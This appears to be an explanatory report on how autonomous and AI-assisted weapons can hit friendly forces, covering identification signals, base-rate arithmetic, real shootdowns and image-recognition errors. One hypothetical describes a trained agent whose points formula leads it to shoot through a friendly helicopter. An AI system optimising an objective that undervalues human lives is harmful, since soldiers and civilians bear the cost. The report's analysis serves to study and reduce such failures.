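# Could AI systems trained for combat harm friendly forces? Target identification, narrow objectives and safety reviews

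## Friendly fire and how a weapon selects a target

Friendly fire is an attack on one's own or allied forces, by accident or in the belief that they are the enemy. Military texts also call it fratricide. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further action by an operator. Navies and air-defence units have had such weapons in narrow roles for decades, and machine learning now gives small drones the same ability. These weapons can select the wrong target, which may be on the side that launched them.

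Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, reports that an American aircraft brought down a US F-16 on 4 December 2026, and that the Pentagon will now call such events "Incorrect Targeting" instead of "friendly fire". This report uses the older term, partly because many of these attacks begin with mistakes made well before anyone aims.

### How common it was before learning systems

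Friendly fire killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in combat in the 1991 Gulf War (24 percent) and caused 72 of the 467 non-fatal wounds (15 percent), according to *Who Goes There* (1993), an Office of Technology Assessment report to the US Congress. These figures shocked people at the time because the usual estimate was a little under two percent of all casualties. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Friendly Fire* traces that estimate to a 1982 Army study of 269 incidents in the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam.

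The lower figure was probably an undercount. Casualty forms had no entry for friendly fire, and an officer's report of it could end a career. Doctors who examined casualties individually found much higher rates. On the Pacific island of Bougainville in 1944, autopsies attributed 24 percent of the deaths examined to friendly weapons. A battalion surgeon's records from New Georgia and Burma attributed 13 percent of deaths to friendly fire, by the Army's narrow definition. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that 15 to 20 percent might be normal. That is a guess from a handful of surveys, several of them from jungle fighting, but every survey the office found suggested that the lower figure was too low.

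The Gulf War percentage also needs care because it depends on how many soldiers the enemy kills. Other causes accounted for 113 of the 148 deaths. If they had caused ten times as many, the same 35 friendly-fire deaths would have made up about 3 percent of the total. An army that dominates the battlefield will therefore have a high share of its deaths caused by friendly fire, even if its gunners make no more mistakes than before.

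Friendly fire often results from poor coordination rather than mistaken identity. In a US Army analysis of 58 direct-fire incidents from the three earlier wars, poor coordination was the main cause in 45 percent and misidentification in 26 percent. A RAND study of 83 mock battles found a similar pattern in training. Of the 18 cases it examined, half would not have happened if the shooter had known where a neighbouring unit was. Preventing another third would have required knowing the positions of single stray vehicles, which is harder. In the remaining sixth, friend and enemy were so close together that only a device for telling them apart would have helped. Someone has to supply the same information about who is where to a machine that picks its own targets.

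### The steps of an engagement

An engagement follows a sequence that soldiers call the kill chain: detect, track, identify, decide, fire, assess. Software has long been taking over parts of it. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives the history in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), starting with a 1943 torpedo that listened for German submarines and steered itself towards the sound.

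Detection establishes only that something is there. A soldier notices movement among the trees or a blip on a radar screen, while software finds a radar echo or a patch of pixels that stands out from its background.

Tracking joins successive detections into one object with a position, a speed and a course. People once did this with pencil and plotting board. By the late 1950s, an American air-defence network called SAGE was generating tracks automatically from radars around the edge of the country and showing its operators which defences were within range. If tracking software mistakenly attaches a friendly aircraft's echo to an enemy's track, the friendly aircraft will be labelled as an enemy in every later step.

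Identifying a target takes several steps. A gunner first works out whether a warm shape is a rock or a vehicle, then whether the vehicle has wheels or tracks. If it is a tank, the gunner must determine who built it and, if it is foreign-made, whether it belongs to an ally or the enemy. The gunner does this partly by looking and partly from knowledge of the battle, such as where friendly units are supposed to be and which way they are heading. Software can compare the object's features with a library of approved targets and hold fire if nothing matches.

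A vehicle's appearance can conflict with other information about the battle. In one Gulf War incident, a group of American tanks had just destroyed two Iraqi tanks when more vehicles appeared, moving in the same direction. Radio reports placed every friendly vehicle in the area behind the group. One gunner noticed on the thermal sight that the new vehicles had hot wheels, a mark of US infantry vehicles, and called out to hold fire. They were American scouts who had gone the wrong way. The gunner used the vehicles' appearance to correct a mistaken belief about where friendly forces were. When appearance itself is misleading, correcting the mistake requires information about the battle, which a weapon that works from its camera alone doesn't have.

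After correctly identifying an enemy, troops must still decide whether to attack. The target may be out of range, or a nearer one may be more dangerous. Rules of engagement, the orders that govern when troops may shoot, also specify whether to treat an unclear object as friendly until proven hostile or hostile until proven friendly. A person weighs all this on the spot. Software can rank the targets and choose when to fire, and in a fully automatic mode it also decides whether to attack, using thresholds and rules that people set beforehand.

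Firing used to be the unreliable step because most bombs and shells missed. Guidance software now steers weapons so accurately that, in the great majority of friendly-fire cases, the weapon hits what someone aimed it at. The first shot is also more likely to kill, which leaves little time to notice a mistake and stop.

Assessment is the last chance to notice a mistake, when a person looks at the result and decides whether to fire again. Software can help by comparing before-and-after images or checking whether a track has vanished. Assessment is a weak safeguard when friendly units are firing at each other. On Guam in August 1944, two battalions of the same American division fired mortars that fell near each other, and each took the other's reply as proof that it faced the Japanese. Tanks also joined the fighting. The mistake was discovered partly because both battalions asked the same artillery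 unit to shell the other. Drones that crash into their targets may skip assessment. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, points out that when jamming cuts the radio link, nobody can check what the drone saw or aimed at, even afterwards.

### Levels of autonomy

The most widely used definitions come from *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a US Department of Defense policy directive. They classify weapons by who selects the target.

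A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that a person has selected, but it may do nearly everything else by itself, including tracking and the final approach. The person may select a specific group, such as one particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a general class, such as every tank of a certain model. Many homing missiles are semi-autonomous. Some of them switch on their sensors only near the end of the flight, and the crew relies on tactics and procedures to ensure that only the chosen target is in view at that moment. If a friendly vehicle has driven into view by then, the missile could hit it even though a person selected a different target at launch.

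An autonomous weapon system selects its own targets. The CAPTOR, a Cold War sea mine, lay anchored in deep water, listened for submarines and launched a torpedo at a hostile one. Its designers kept the danger to their own side low by relying on friendly submarine crews to know where the mines were and stay away.

An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon that a person monitors and can stop. The Patriot air-defence missile and the Aegis system on US warships have had such a mode since the 1980s, for raids with too many targets for people to handle one by one. CNAS considers autonomous weapons more likely than semi-autonomous ones to hit friendly forces or civilians, because no person has chosen the target.

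The same machine can move between these levels. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone that its maker, Anduril, markets as able to carry out a whole mission under supervision. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each attack. A change of orders could remove that approval without any change to the hardware. If a commander sends a swarm of drones against one tank formation and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive, it is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks, and any tank they find might belong to someone else.

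### Two ways to train the software

Older weapons follow rules that engineers wrote. *AI and Autonomy in War* (Lewis, 2018) explains that machine learning lets a program learn patterns from examples without explicit programming, and the result depends heavily on the quality of those examples. Two kinds of training matter for friendly fire.

The first produces a recogniser. Developers collect many thousands of images, and people give each one a label such as tank, truck, helicopter or empty field. The program predicts a label for an image, compares it with the right answer and adjusts its internal numbers slightly to make the next prediction closer. After many rounds, it can take a new image and give each label a score. Developers then choose a threshold, say 0.90, above which the system treats the object as a target. The score measures resemblance to the training images, so it doesn't indicate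 which side a tank belongs to unless the two sides' tanks look different and the labels recorded the difference.

The second produces an agent, a program that chooses actions. It practises in a simulated battle, where a formula called the reward function adds points for some results, such as a destroyed missile, and subtracts points for others. At first the agent acts almost at random. Training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely, and over a very large number of simulated battles the agent develops tactics that nobody wrote down. Google's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. The agent learns what its side values only through the points, so anything the formula leaves out has no effect on its score.

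One weapon can contain both, with a recogniser that labels the objects and an agent that decides what to do about them.

### Three failures, one shootdown

A hypothetical case shows why it matters which part goes wrong. An air-defence battery guards a port at night against missiles and drones, and its crew has switched it to automatic. The battery shoots down a friendly helicopter returning low over the water with a broken transponder, the radio that would have identified it as friendly.

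The most familiar explanation is that the system misidentifies the helicopter. Seen head-on through spray, the helicopter looks like the attack drones in the training images, and the recogniser scores it as a drone at 0.93, just over the threshold. The remedy is to improve identification by training on more images of helicopters in bad weather, adding a second sensor, or raising the threshold, although a higher threshold would let some real drones through.

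Suppose instead that the battery doesn't use the recogniser, and the crew has told it to engage anything that flies towards the port below 200 metres, faster than 150 kilometres an hour, without a transponder reply. The battery measures everything correctly, but the helicopter meets every condition because the target description also fits friendly aircraft. More accurate sensors would still find a match, so someone has to rewrite the description, for instance to exclude a corridor for returning aircraft. This problem is older than machine learning. In 1991, an American missile built to home in on radars lost the Iraqi radar it was meant for and locked on to a US radar nearby.

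In the last version, the battery has correctly labelled the helicopter as a friend, and an enemy missile is approaching behind it. The agent in control was trained with a reward of 100 points for stopping a missile and a penalty of 50 for losing a friendly aircraft. If it fires at once, it has a 95 percent chance of stopping the missile and a 40 percent chance of hitting the helicopter, for an average score of 95 − 20 = 75 points. If it waits for a clear shot, its chance of stopping the missile drops to 60 percent, for an average of 60 points, so it fires at once. Better identification would not prevent this, and neither would a narrower description of targets, since the missile is a proper target. The problem is that the objective gives too little weight to friendly lives. With these numbers, a penalty above 87.5 points would make waiting the better choice. The designers could also forbid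 any shot with a friend in its path, whatever the score.

The wreck would look the same each time, so investigators would need the battery's records to know which fault to fix. The third version also fits poorly with the usual definitions of friendly fire. The US Army's training command defined it in the early 1990s as firing on friends while "believing that you are engaging the enemy", but in this version the battery had not misidentified its target as an enemy. The Pentagon directive's broader term, unintended engagement, covers all three versions because it means the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target.

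### How far autonomous targeting has spread

By late 2026, weapons that choose their own targets are in combat use, though there is little public evidence of how many. Israel's Harpy drone has been able to find and attack radars by itself since the early 1990s. In February 2025, Russia deployed the V2U, a drone that Ukrainian intelligence says can search for, select and strike targets without an operator. According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz, autonomous drones have killed both soldiers and civilians in Ukraine. Just Security found no report of an offensive, fully autonomous American weapon in service, and no Pentagon statement ruling one out. The US military is preparing for wider use. A new command for unmanned forces is due to begin operating on 1 October 2027, according to a memo described by Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare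 Command*.

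## Telling friend from foe by signals, and why rare enemies cause errors

A radar echo seldom reveals which side an aircraft belongs to, so armed forces rely on their own aircraft to identify themselves. Friendly aircraft answer coded questions, report their positions and keep to routes the gunners know. Software can check this faster than a crew, but a missing or late signal misleads both. Friendly aircraft usually far outnumber enemy ones, so even a rare fault can produce as many false targets as real ones.

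### A coded question and answer

IFF (identification friend or foe) identifies friendly vehicles by sending a coded radio question that their transponders answer. A device called an interrogator, usually working alongside a radar, sends a pattern of pulses towards the unknown aircraft. The transponder decodes the pulses and, if it recognises the question, sends a coded reply on a different frequency. RF Cafe's *IFF Identification Friend or Foe* gives 1,030 megahertz for the question and 1,090 for the reply as a common pair. The interrogator uses the reply's direction and delay to match it to a radar track, which the display then marks as a friend.

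European Security & Defence's *Identification Friend or Foe* (2022) explains that civil air traffic control uses the same two frequencies, and that a civil reply gives the aircraft's identity and altitude. Any aircraft can carry a civil transponder, so such a reply doesn't prove that the aircraft is friendly. The military formats, Mode 4 and its successor Mode 5, encrypt both the question and the answer. BAE Systems' *Identification Friend or Foe (IFF)* describes the company's small cryptographic computer, which needs a new key each day. An enemy without that day's key can't produce a valid answer, so a valid answer is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly.

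Mode 5 also has a special query that the weapon sends as a final check before firing, according to *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF*, a fiscal year 2014 assessment by the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E. The target's transponder replies even if the crew has left it on standby.

### Position reports and planned routes

A vehicle can also find its position by satellite and send it over a data network, so that every weapon on the network can plot it. US and allied ships and fighters use a network called Link 16. *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams* (Wilkins, Lee and Berry, 2011) describes software that used such reports to monitor Army units with hundreds of soldiers, vehicles and robots. Friendly positions were accurate to within GPS error, but enemy positions, which other software inferred from sensor data, were highly uncertain. These reports show gunners where nearby friendly units are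 before anyone takes aim, which would have prevented half of the mock-battle shootings that RAND examined.

Planned routes don't need a radio. Commanders publish corridors, heights and speeds for returning aircraft, and gunners treat anything that follows them as probably friendly. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, recommended safe return corridors to protect aircraft whose IFF had failed to identify them. But everyone has to work from the same plan, and an enemy who learns the route can fly along it.

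### How the signals fail

An aircraft's transponder may be switched off or broken, and the crew may not know. A power failure that didn't show in the cockpit is the most likely reason a British Tornado gave no answer before a US Patriot battery shot it down in 2003, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

A working transponder can't send a valid reply if its crew has loaded the wrong day's key, and the gunners can make the same mistake with their interrogator. A jammer can block the interrogation or the reply by filling its frequency with noise. Jamming GPS makes friendly vehicles lose their position or report a wrong one.

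Position reports also go out of date. A jet flying at 250 metres a second is 2.5 kilometres from where a ten-second-old report puts it. Software matching the report to a radar track may find nothing there or choose a different aircraft. A tank moving at 10 metres a second would be only 100 metres from its reported position, but in close fighting the report could place it on the wrong side of a ridge.

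Differences between forces' equipment also cause problems. When DOT&E wrote its assessment, each US military service was developing its own Mode 5 equipment, and so were some NATO countries. In a two-week trial off the US East Coast in June 2013, US and allied aircraft flew 272 sorties to test whether these devices worked together. Many did, but the testers found faults when the Patriot and Aegis air-defence systems sent identification requests to aircraft. Aegis couldn't take part at first because its manual gave the wrong start-up procedure. Some command systems that had identified a friend by Mode 5 couldn't pass the result over Link 16 because they used different versions of the message format.

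In the early hours of 22 December 2024, several such faults occurred together on the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg, which was guarding an aircraft carrier in the Red Sea against Houthi missiles and drones. The ship fired at two US Super Hornet jets returning to the carrier. One missile hit the first jet, whose crew had ejected, and the other passed a plane length or two behind the second. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the Navy's investigation found that the cruiser's IFF had been failing on and off. The display showed stale replies and left out Mode 5 replies, and the sailors on watch didn't know that IFF wasn't working. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that Link 16 had also been down for about three hours earlier that evening, and that observers on the ship believed all friendly aircraft had already landed.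 Because of these faults, the system showed both jets as "unknown", and the crew took the first for an anti-ship missile. The Navy later found the IFF software problem on other ships as well.

The cause is less clear in a 2026 case involving two allies. On the night of 1 March, Kuwaiti forces shot down three US F-15E fighters during Iranian missile and drone attacks. All six crew members survived. *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement from CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, attributed the loss to Kuwaiti air defences. Later reports, described in EurAsian Times' *Hornet Downs Eagles*, name a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter instead. Binnie's *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* reports that Iranian pilots said on state television that their own intrusion caused the confusion, though they have an obvious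 interest in saying so. None of these accounts establishes whether IFF failed or whether anyone used it.

### Why silence is weak evidence of an enemy

An opinion article from the Jewish Policy Center says that if an aircraft doesn't send the correct code, the operator "must assume it is a threat". Whether that assumption is reasonable depends on how many friendly aircraft also fail to send the code.

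Suppose that enemy aircraft never answer and friendly ones fail to answer one time in a hundred. If there are 1,000 friendly aircraft for each enemy, about ten friends and one enemy will be silent. A silent aircraft then has a one in eleven chance of being hostile. Airliners and other neutral aircraft lower the chance further, because they don't carry military codes.

Repeating the query may not help much, because a transponder without power won't reply however many times it is queried. If passing noise had drowned out the first reply, a second or third query would probably get through, so repeated silence would be stronger evidence that the aircraft was not friendly. If the interrogator is faulty, as on the Gettysburg, any friendly aircraft may appear silent, and the crew can learn almost nothing from silence about which side an aircraft is on.

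The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 "performed very poorly" in Iraq in 2003. Training exercises had shown the same weakness for years, and the board was puzzled that nobody had found the money and support to fix it.

### The arithmetic of rare enemies

A careful system weighs the silence with other evidence, such as speed, height and direction of approach, before it declares a track hostile. A very accurate one might declare 99 percent of real enemies hostile, with a false alarm rate (the share of friendly objects that it declares hostile) of only 0.1 percent.

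These two figures don't tell a gunner how often a "hostile" declaration is right. That also depends on the base rate, the share of all detected objects that really are enemies. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, combines the three:

share of declarations that are right = d / (d + a × N)

Here d is the detection rate, a is the false alarm rate and N is the number of friendly tracks for each hostile one. With 1,000 friendly tracks per enemy, the share of hostile declarations that are correct is 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.001 × 1,000), or 49.7 percent. The system almost always detects the enemy, but it also declares an average of one friend hostile, so about half of its hostile declarations are wrong. With 4,000 friendly tracks per enemy, it declares an average of four friends hostile, and the correct share falls to 19.8 percent.

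The second ratio comes from the 2003 Iraq war, in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during 30 days when Patriot batteries engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board called this a 4,000-to-1 ratio of friends to enemies. Patriots also fired on coalition aircraft in two incidents. That is about one mistake per 20,000 sorties, a far lower rate than the imaginary system's 0.1 percent, but on these figures two of the Patriots' eleven targets were friendly aircraft.

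At 1,000 to 1, catching every enemy would raise the share of correct declarations only from 49.7 to 50 percent. Raising it further requires a lower false alarm rate. For 99 percent of declarations to be right, the system can make only one false declaration for every 99 correct ones, so a × N must be no more than 0.01. The false alarm rate can then be at most 0.001 percent at 1,000 to 1, or one friend in 100,000 mistaken for an enemy, and 0.00025 percent at 4,000 to 1, or one in 400,000.

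Such a rate is also hard to demonstrate. By a common statistical rule of thumb, testers need about 1.2 million independent trials without an error to be 95 percent confident that errors are rarer than one in 400,000. Even if all 272 sorties of the 2013 trial had gone perfectly, they would have shown only that errors affected fewer than about one sortie in 90.

A second test can make hostile declarations much more reliable if it fails for different reasons from the first. If both tests have the same 99 and 0.1 percent rates, their mistakes are unrelated, and the system declares a track hostile only when they agree, 99.9 percent of its declarations will be right when friends outnumber enemies 1,000 to 1. The system will, however, miss about twice as many enemies as with one test. If the second test is also wrong in half the cases where the first mistakes a friend for an enemy, perhaps because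 both depend on the same data link, only about 66 percent of the declarations will be right. A camera might provide a more independent check than a second radio signal, although image recognition also makes errors.

The ratio of friends to enemies also changes by the hour. During a heavy raid there might be only five friendly tracks for each hostile one, and 99.5 percent of the imaginary system's warnings would be correct. When the raid ends and friendly aircraft come home, its warnings become much less reliable, even though its settings haven't changed. A crew that has just seen a string of correct warnings has little reason to expect this.

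The raid can also raise the false alarm rate, because crews are busy and radio channels are crowded. The Gettysburg and Kuwait shootdowns both came during or soon after missile and drone attacks. According to Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, the F-16 lost on 4 December 2026 also went down during or soon after such attacks. An error rate that testers measured on a quiet range may be far too low for these conditions.

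### Fewer friends shot, more enemies let through

Raising the threshold for declaring a target hostile reduces false alarms but lets some real enemies through, as in the port battery example. The number missed depends on how well the system separates enemies from friends.

The table continues the example, assuming that the system scores each track and that friendly and hostile scores each follow a bell curve. The first row is the system described above, and each later row uses a higher threshold.

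| Friends declared hostile, per million | Enemies detected | Declarations that are right at 1,000 to 1 | Declarations that are right at 4,000 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99% | 50% | 20% |
| 100 | 96% | 91% | 70% |
| 10 | 88% | 99% | 96% |
| 2.5 | 80% | 99.7% | 99% |

At the strictest setting, a friendly aircraft is 400 times safer than at the loosest, but one enemy in five gets through. A defence with that detection rate would have missed about two of the nine missiles over Iraq. Commanders at the time feared chemical warheads, so they might understandably have preferred a looser setting. The right threshold depends on what a missed enemy would do and what a mistaken shot would destroy, and no sensor can measure either.

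Assuming that scores follow a bell curve often makes the trade-off between protecting friendly aircraft and stopping missiles look better than it is. A friendly jet with a dead transponder, diving towards a ship, may score as high as a real missile. A threshold high enough to spare that jet would also let most missiles through. For faults like this, repairing the transponder or giving returning aircraft a different approach helps more than changing the threshold.

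### Tower 22

On 28 January 2024, a drone launched by an Iranian-backed militia hit Tower 22, a small US base in Jordan, killing three American soldiers and wounding more than 70. The first explanation was that an enemy had been mistaken for a friend, the reverse of the error that causes friendly fire. *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* (Baldor and Madhani, 2024) cited two anonymous officials who said that troops at the base might have mistaken the drone for an American one returning at the same time, and so made no attempt to shoot it down.

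Officials soon gave reporters a different account, published in The Spokesman-Review. They said the drone had probably flown too low for anyone to detect, and that the base had no weapons that could shoot drones down, only electronic equipment for disabling them or pushing them off course.

The Army's investigation doesn't fully support either version. Part of its report became public in 2025, and Stars and Stripes (2025) described it in detail. At 5:30 a.m., the watch team was following a US drone as it finished a flight. A minute later, an unknown object appeared on the radar display, approaching from the south. The team kept its attention and its powerful camera on the friendly drone as it came in to land. Nobody assessed the unknown object, and four minutes later it exploded in the living quarters. The radars couldn't classify an object as a drone. Members of the team said they hadn't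 seen the attacker on their screens, only two objects they took for birds or thought too far away to matter.

The returning drone contributed mainly by distracting people. The investigators blamed the team for failing to assess the object at all, not for concluding that it was friendly. The Army withheld more than half of the 4,500-page report, so some uncertainty remains. A US air-defence system with IFF might have helped, but only if someone had questioned the object. The Jewish Policy Center made the stronger claim that such a system would have prevented any confusion. Commanders had turned down the base's requests for one and for a better radar.

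The case also shows why using one threshold for every response is a mistake. Shooting at an unknown object may kill a friend, but ordering people into bunkers only interrupts their sleep. Four minutes was enough time to give that order, and it would have been sensible even if the object had only a small chance of being hostile. But people stop responding to alarms that are nearly always false. Wilkins and colleagues mention a children's intensive care unit where 86 percent of alarms were false, and they thought that rate would probably make a monitor useless in fast-moving operations.

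### Small drones

Small, cheap drones make identification harder for both sides. Most US military drones carry miniature IFF transponders, according to the Jewish Policy Center, but an encrypted transponder could cost more than a single-use drone worth a few hundred dollars. Someone would also have to load each transponder with the day's key, and the enemy could recover the equipment from any drone that crashed. Position reports need a radio link, which jamming often cuts. Identification by planned route works for a drone that flies to a known place, but not for one that roams in search of targets.

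In the best-documented recent mistake, the US military used a laser on 26 February 2026 to shoot down a drone near Fort Hancock, Texas, that it considered threatening. *Our heads are exploding* (Funk and Toropin, 2026) reported that the drone belonged to US Customs and Border Protection. Officials cited in DroneXL's *Pentagon Laser Shoots Down CBP Drone* (2026) said the agency hadn't told the Pentagon it was flying there. DroneXL's *Pentagon Shoots Down Its Own $30M CBP Drone* (2026) puts the drone's cost at about $30 million and reports that the agencies had no reliable way to coordinate in real time. Agencies that could lose track of such an expensive aircraft would find it even harder to keep track of thousands of cheap ones.

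The border also has a great deal of other drone traffic. Officials counted more than 27,000 drones within 500 metres of it in the last six months of 2024, or roughly 150 a day. Many belonged to smugglers, so an unknown drone there was quite likely to be involved in something illegal, but that did not make it an armed threat. A system that treated every unknown drone as an attacker would have misidentified many of them.

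Jamming is even less selective than shooting. A jammer that fills a radio band with noise disrupts every nearby drone using that band, including its own side's, unless commanders reserve some frequencies or switch the jammer off when friendly drones pass. Figures on how many of their own drones Ukrainian and Russian forces have jammed or shot down are hard to find, so outsiders cannot say how common this is.

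Telling friend from foe could matter more as drones take over air defence. By February 2026, interceptor drones accounted for about 30 percent of the Russian drones that Ukraine destroyed, according to *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones* (Romanenko, 2026). Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* reports that in a combat trial the same year, an interceptor brought down a Russian attack drone with 95 percent of the process from launch to impact automated. Each interceptor is a small friendly drone, often flying close to the enemy drone it is chasing. If several interceptors choose their own targets in the same airspace, each will need a way to rule out the others.

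## How image recognition mistakes friendly units for targets

Many small drones and ground vehicles carry no transponder, and jamming can block the signals of those that do. A weapon searching for targets may then have to tell friend from enemy by camera image alone. Recognition software works well on objects that resemble its training pictures, but armies alter their vehicles, move to new terrain and sometimes use the same equipment as the enemy.

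### From pixels to a score

A digital image is a grid of numbers that record the brightness of each pixel. A recogniser multiplies and adds these numbers in many layers. Early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, and later ones to combinations of them, such as a row of wheels or a gun barrel. Training, rather than an engineer, selects these patterns by strengthening whichever ones help to predict the labels, including accidental ones. If most of the pictures labelled "enemy tank" show desert, sand may raise the score for that label.

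The last layer produces one raw score for each class on the developers' list. A common formula, called softmax, turns the raw scores into confidence scores that add up to one:

confidence in class i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_n))

Here z_i is the raw score for class i, n is the number of classes and e is about 2.718. Suppose the list contains enemy tank, enemy truck, friendly tank and friendly truck, and a picture of an ordinary enemy tank gets raw scores of 9, 6, 5.5 and 5. The formula gives "enemy tank" a confidence of 0.91, just over a threshold of 0.90.

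With video, the software may repeat this for every frame. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Hendrix (2026) interviewed Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a history of Maven, the Pentagon's image-recognition project. Manson said the labels in early versions flickered on and off because the software detected an object in one frame and missed it in the next. Operators found the flickering so distracting that they soon stopped using the software.

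Flicker would be more serious in a weapon that fired as soon as a single frame passed the threshold. If a friendly truck had a one in 1,000 chance of passing in any frame, and the frames were independent, it would have a 26 percent chance of passing at least once in ten seconds of video at 30 frames a second. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the real figure would be lower. Designers can require a label to persist for a second or two before the weapon fires, which removes brief errors. But if the truck looks like a target from a particular angle, the error will last as long as the camera views it from that angle.

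### Objects that are not on the list

Now suppose an allied ambulance drives into view, and the training pictures included none of its type. It doesn't look much like anything on the list, and its raw scores are 2, −1, −1.5 and −2. These are far lower than the tank's, but the gaps between them are the same, and the formula depends only on the gaps. "Enemy tank" again gets 0.91. The four confidence scores must add up to one, so they can't show that the ambulance resembles none of the classes.

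The threshold does prevent the weapon from firing at some strange objects. If the ambulance had resembled all four classes about equally, each would have scored around 0.25 and the weapon would not have fired. The danger is a strange object that looks a little more like an enemy tank than like any other class.

Designers can let the software label an object "unknown" in several ways. They can add a class called "other" and fill it with pictures of buses, haystacks and cows, though this works only for objects that resemble those pictures. They can score each class separately and label the object "unknown" if every score is low. Or they can measure how far the object lies from everything in the training set and reject it if the distance is too great. A strict cutoff will also reject real enemy vehicles in odd light or at odd angles, so developers may be tempted to loosen it. An "unknown" label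 also doesn't protect an allied tank of the same model as the enemy's, because the training set contains many pictures of that model.

### The Air Force test of 2021

In 2021, Daniel Simpson, a US Air Force major general working on intelligence and surveillance, disclosed an experiment in which a targeting program greatly overestimated its accuracy, as reported in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program performed well on data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slanting angle. When it then received data from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above, it was right perhaps 25 percent of the time, but its confidence was 90 percent.

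The 90 percent figure was the program's own confidence score, not an accuracy measured by its developers. A 90 percent score implies about 100 mistakes in 1,000 answers, but the program would have made about 750. Raising the confidence threshold prevents few mistakes when wrong answers score as high as right ones.

The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the experiment doesn't show which of them caused the failure. Simpson blamed the training data rather than the algorithm. The general problem is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a system was trained on and those it is used in. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former naval aviator, attributes such failures to training sets with too many pictures from one viewpoint and too few from others. An air force can't easily film Russian or Chinese missiles from every side, the way a car company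 can send out more cars to film pedestrians. Developers increasingly fill the gaps with artificial images made from real ones, but these may not reproduce the unusual features of a real scene.

Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher at the UN's disarmament institute, doubts that more data can ever close the gap completely. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* quotes his argument that a battlefield will always vary more than the data used to build and check a system. That seems right as a general rule, but it doesn't establish how large the remaining error will be, and for some targets it could be small.

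### Why a friend can look like an enemy

The hardest case arises when both sides use the same equipment, and it needs no distribution shift. Russia and Ukraine both entered their war with the Soviet-designed T-72 tank. If a recogniser identifies T-72s without error, and three in ten of those in an area are friendly, then three in ten of its targets will be friendly. Painted markings may help, but mud covers them and an enemy can copy them. Information from outside the image, such as position reports, would help more than a better camera.

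Captured equipment creates the same problem more suddenly, because a tank can change sides within hours while its training label stays the same. Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) gives the hypothetical example of a T-72 used by a US-led coalition, which a model classifies as hostile with 89 percent confidence because it matches enemy vehicles in the training data. The article also states that captured and non-NATO equipment caused problems for the coalition's targeting systems in 2003, though it describes no specific incident. The example is still a fair illustration of how the software works, because a change of owners doesn't affect how well a tank matches earlier pictures.

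Friendly vehicles may also be scarce in the training data, because developers of a targeting system have a more obvious reason to collect pictures of enemy equipment than of their own side's. An army should be able to correct this more easily than a shortage of enemy pictures, since it can photograph its own tanks from any angle and in any weather. Pictures of allied vehicles take more effort to collect. The hardest vehicles to include are those a unit has only just acquired, such as civilian pickup trucks bought or commandeered during the fighting.

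Some of the labels will be wrong too. Manson told The Wire China that in Maven's early years, the project asked military volunteers to label its images. Their work was inconsistent, and some grew so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the pictures. The project turned to commercial firms, with mixed results, and the agency that oversees part of Maven now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone. If labellers mark friendly vehicles as enemy ones often enough, the software will learn to make the same mistake.

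Damage and camouflage change a vehicle's shape. Crews add nets, branches and anti-drone cages, and a shell can remove a turret. Camouflage mostly makes software miss things, which does friendly troops no direct harm, but a net may also hide the one feature that distinguishes a friendly vehicle from an enemy one. In the 1991 incident described earlier, a gunner recognised American scouts by their vehicles' hot wheels. Mud or a skirt of improvised armour could have hidden those wheels from a gunner or a camera. New uniforms could also disrupt the recognition of combatants, according to Colijn and Podar (2025) in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, although they offer no measurements.

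An enemy may cause some of this confusion deliberately, by making its own vehicles look friendly or harmless, or by tampering with the data that developers use. Such deception can lead to friendly fire indirectly, because commanders who have lost soldiers to a disguised enemy have good reason to distrust the label "friend" and to lower the threshold for shooting.

### Maven against human analysts

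Several accuracy figures for Maven are public, which is unusual for a military image recognition system. The project began in 2017 with software that picked out objects in drone video, and it grew into a digital map that combines many kinds of intelligence. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that a user can select a target the software has detected, compare the available weapons and order the strike. A mistake by Maven therefore leads to a strike only if a person orders one.

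Early reports disagree about how accurate the software was. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports about 80 percent accuracy in identifying people, vehicles and types of building, one week into combat trials in the Middle East. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Manson's book, reports that detections were wrong more than half the time in early use in Somalia. The two figures may measure different things. Software can find most of the vehicles in a scene and still produce more false detections than true ones if it also marks rocks and bushes as vehicles.

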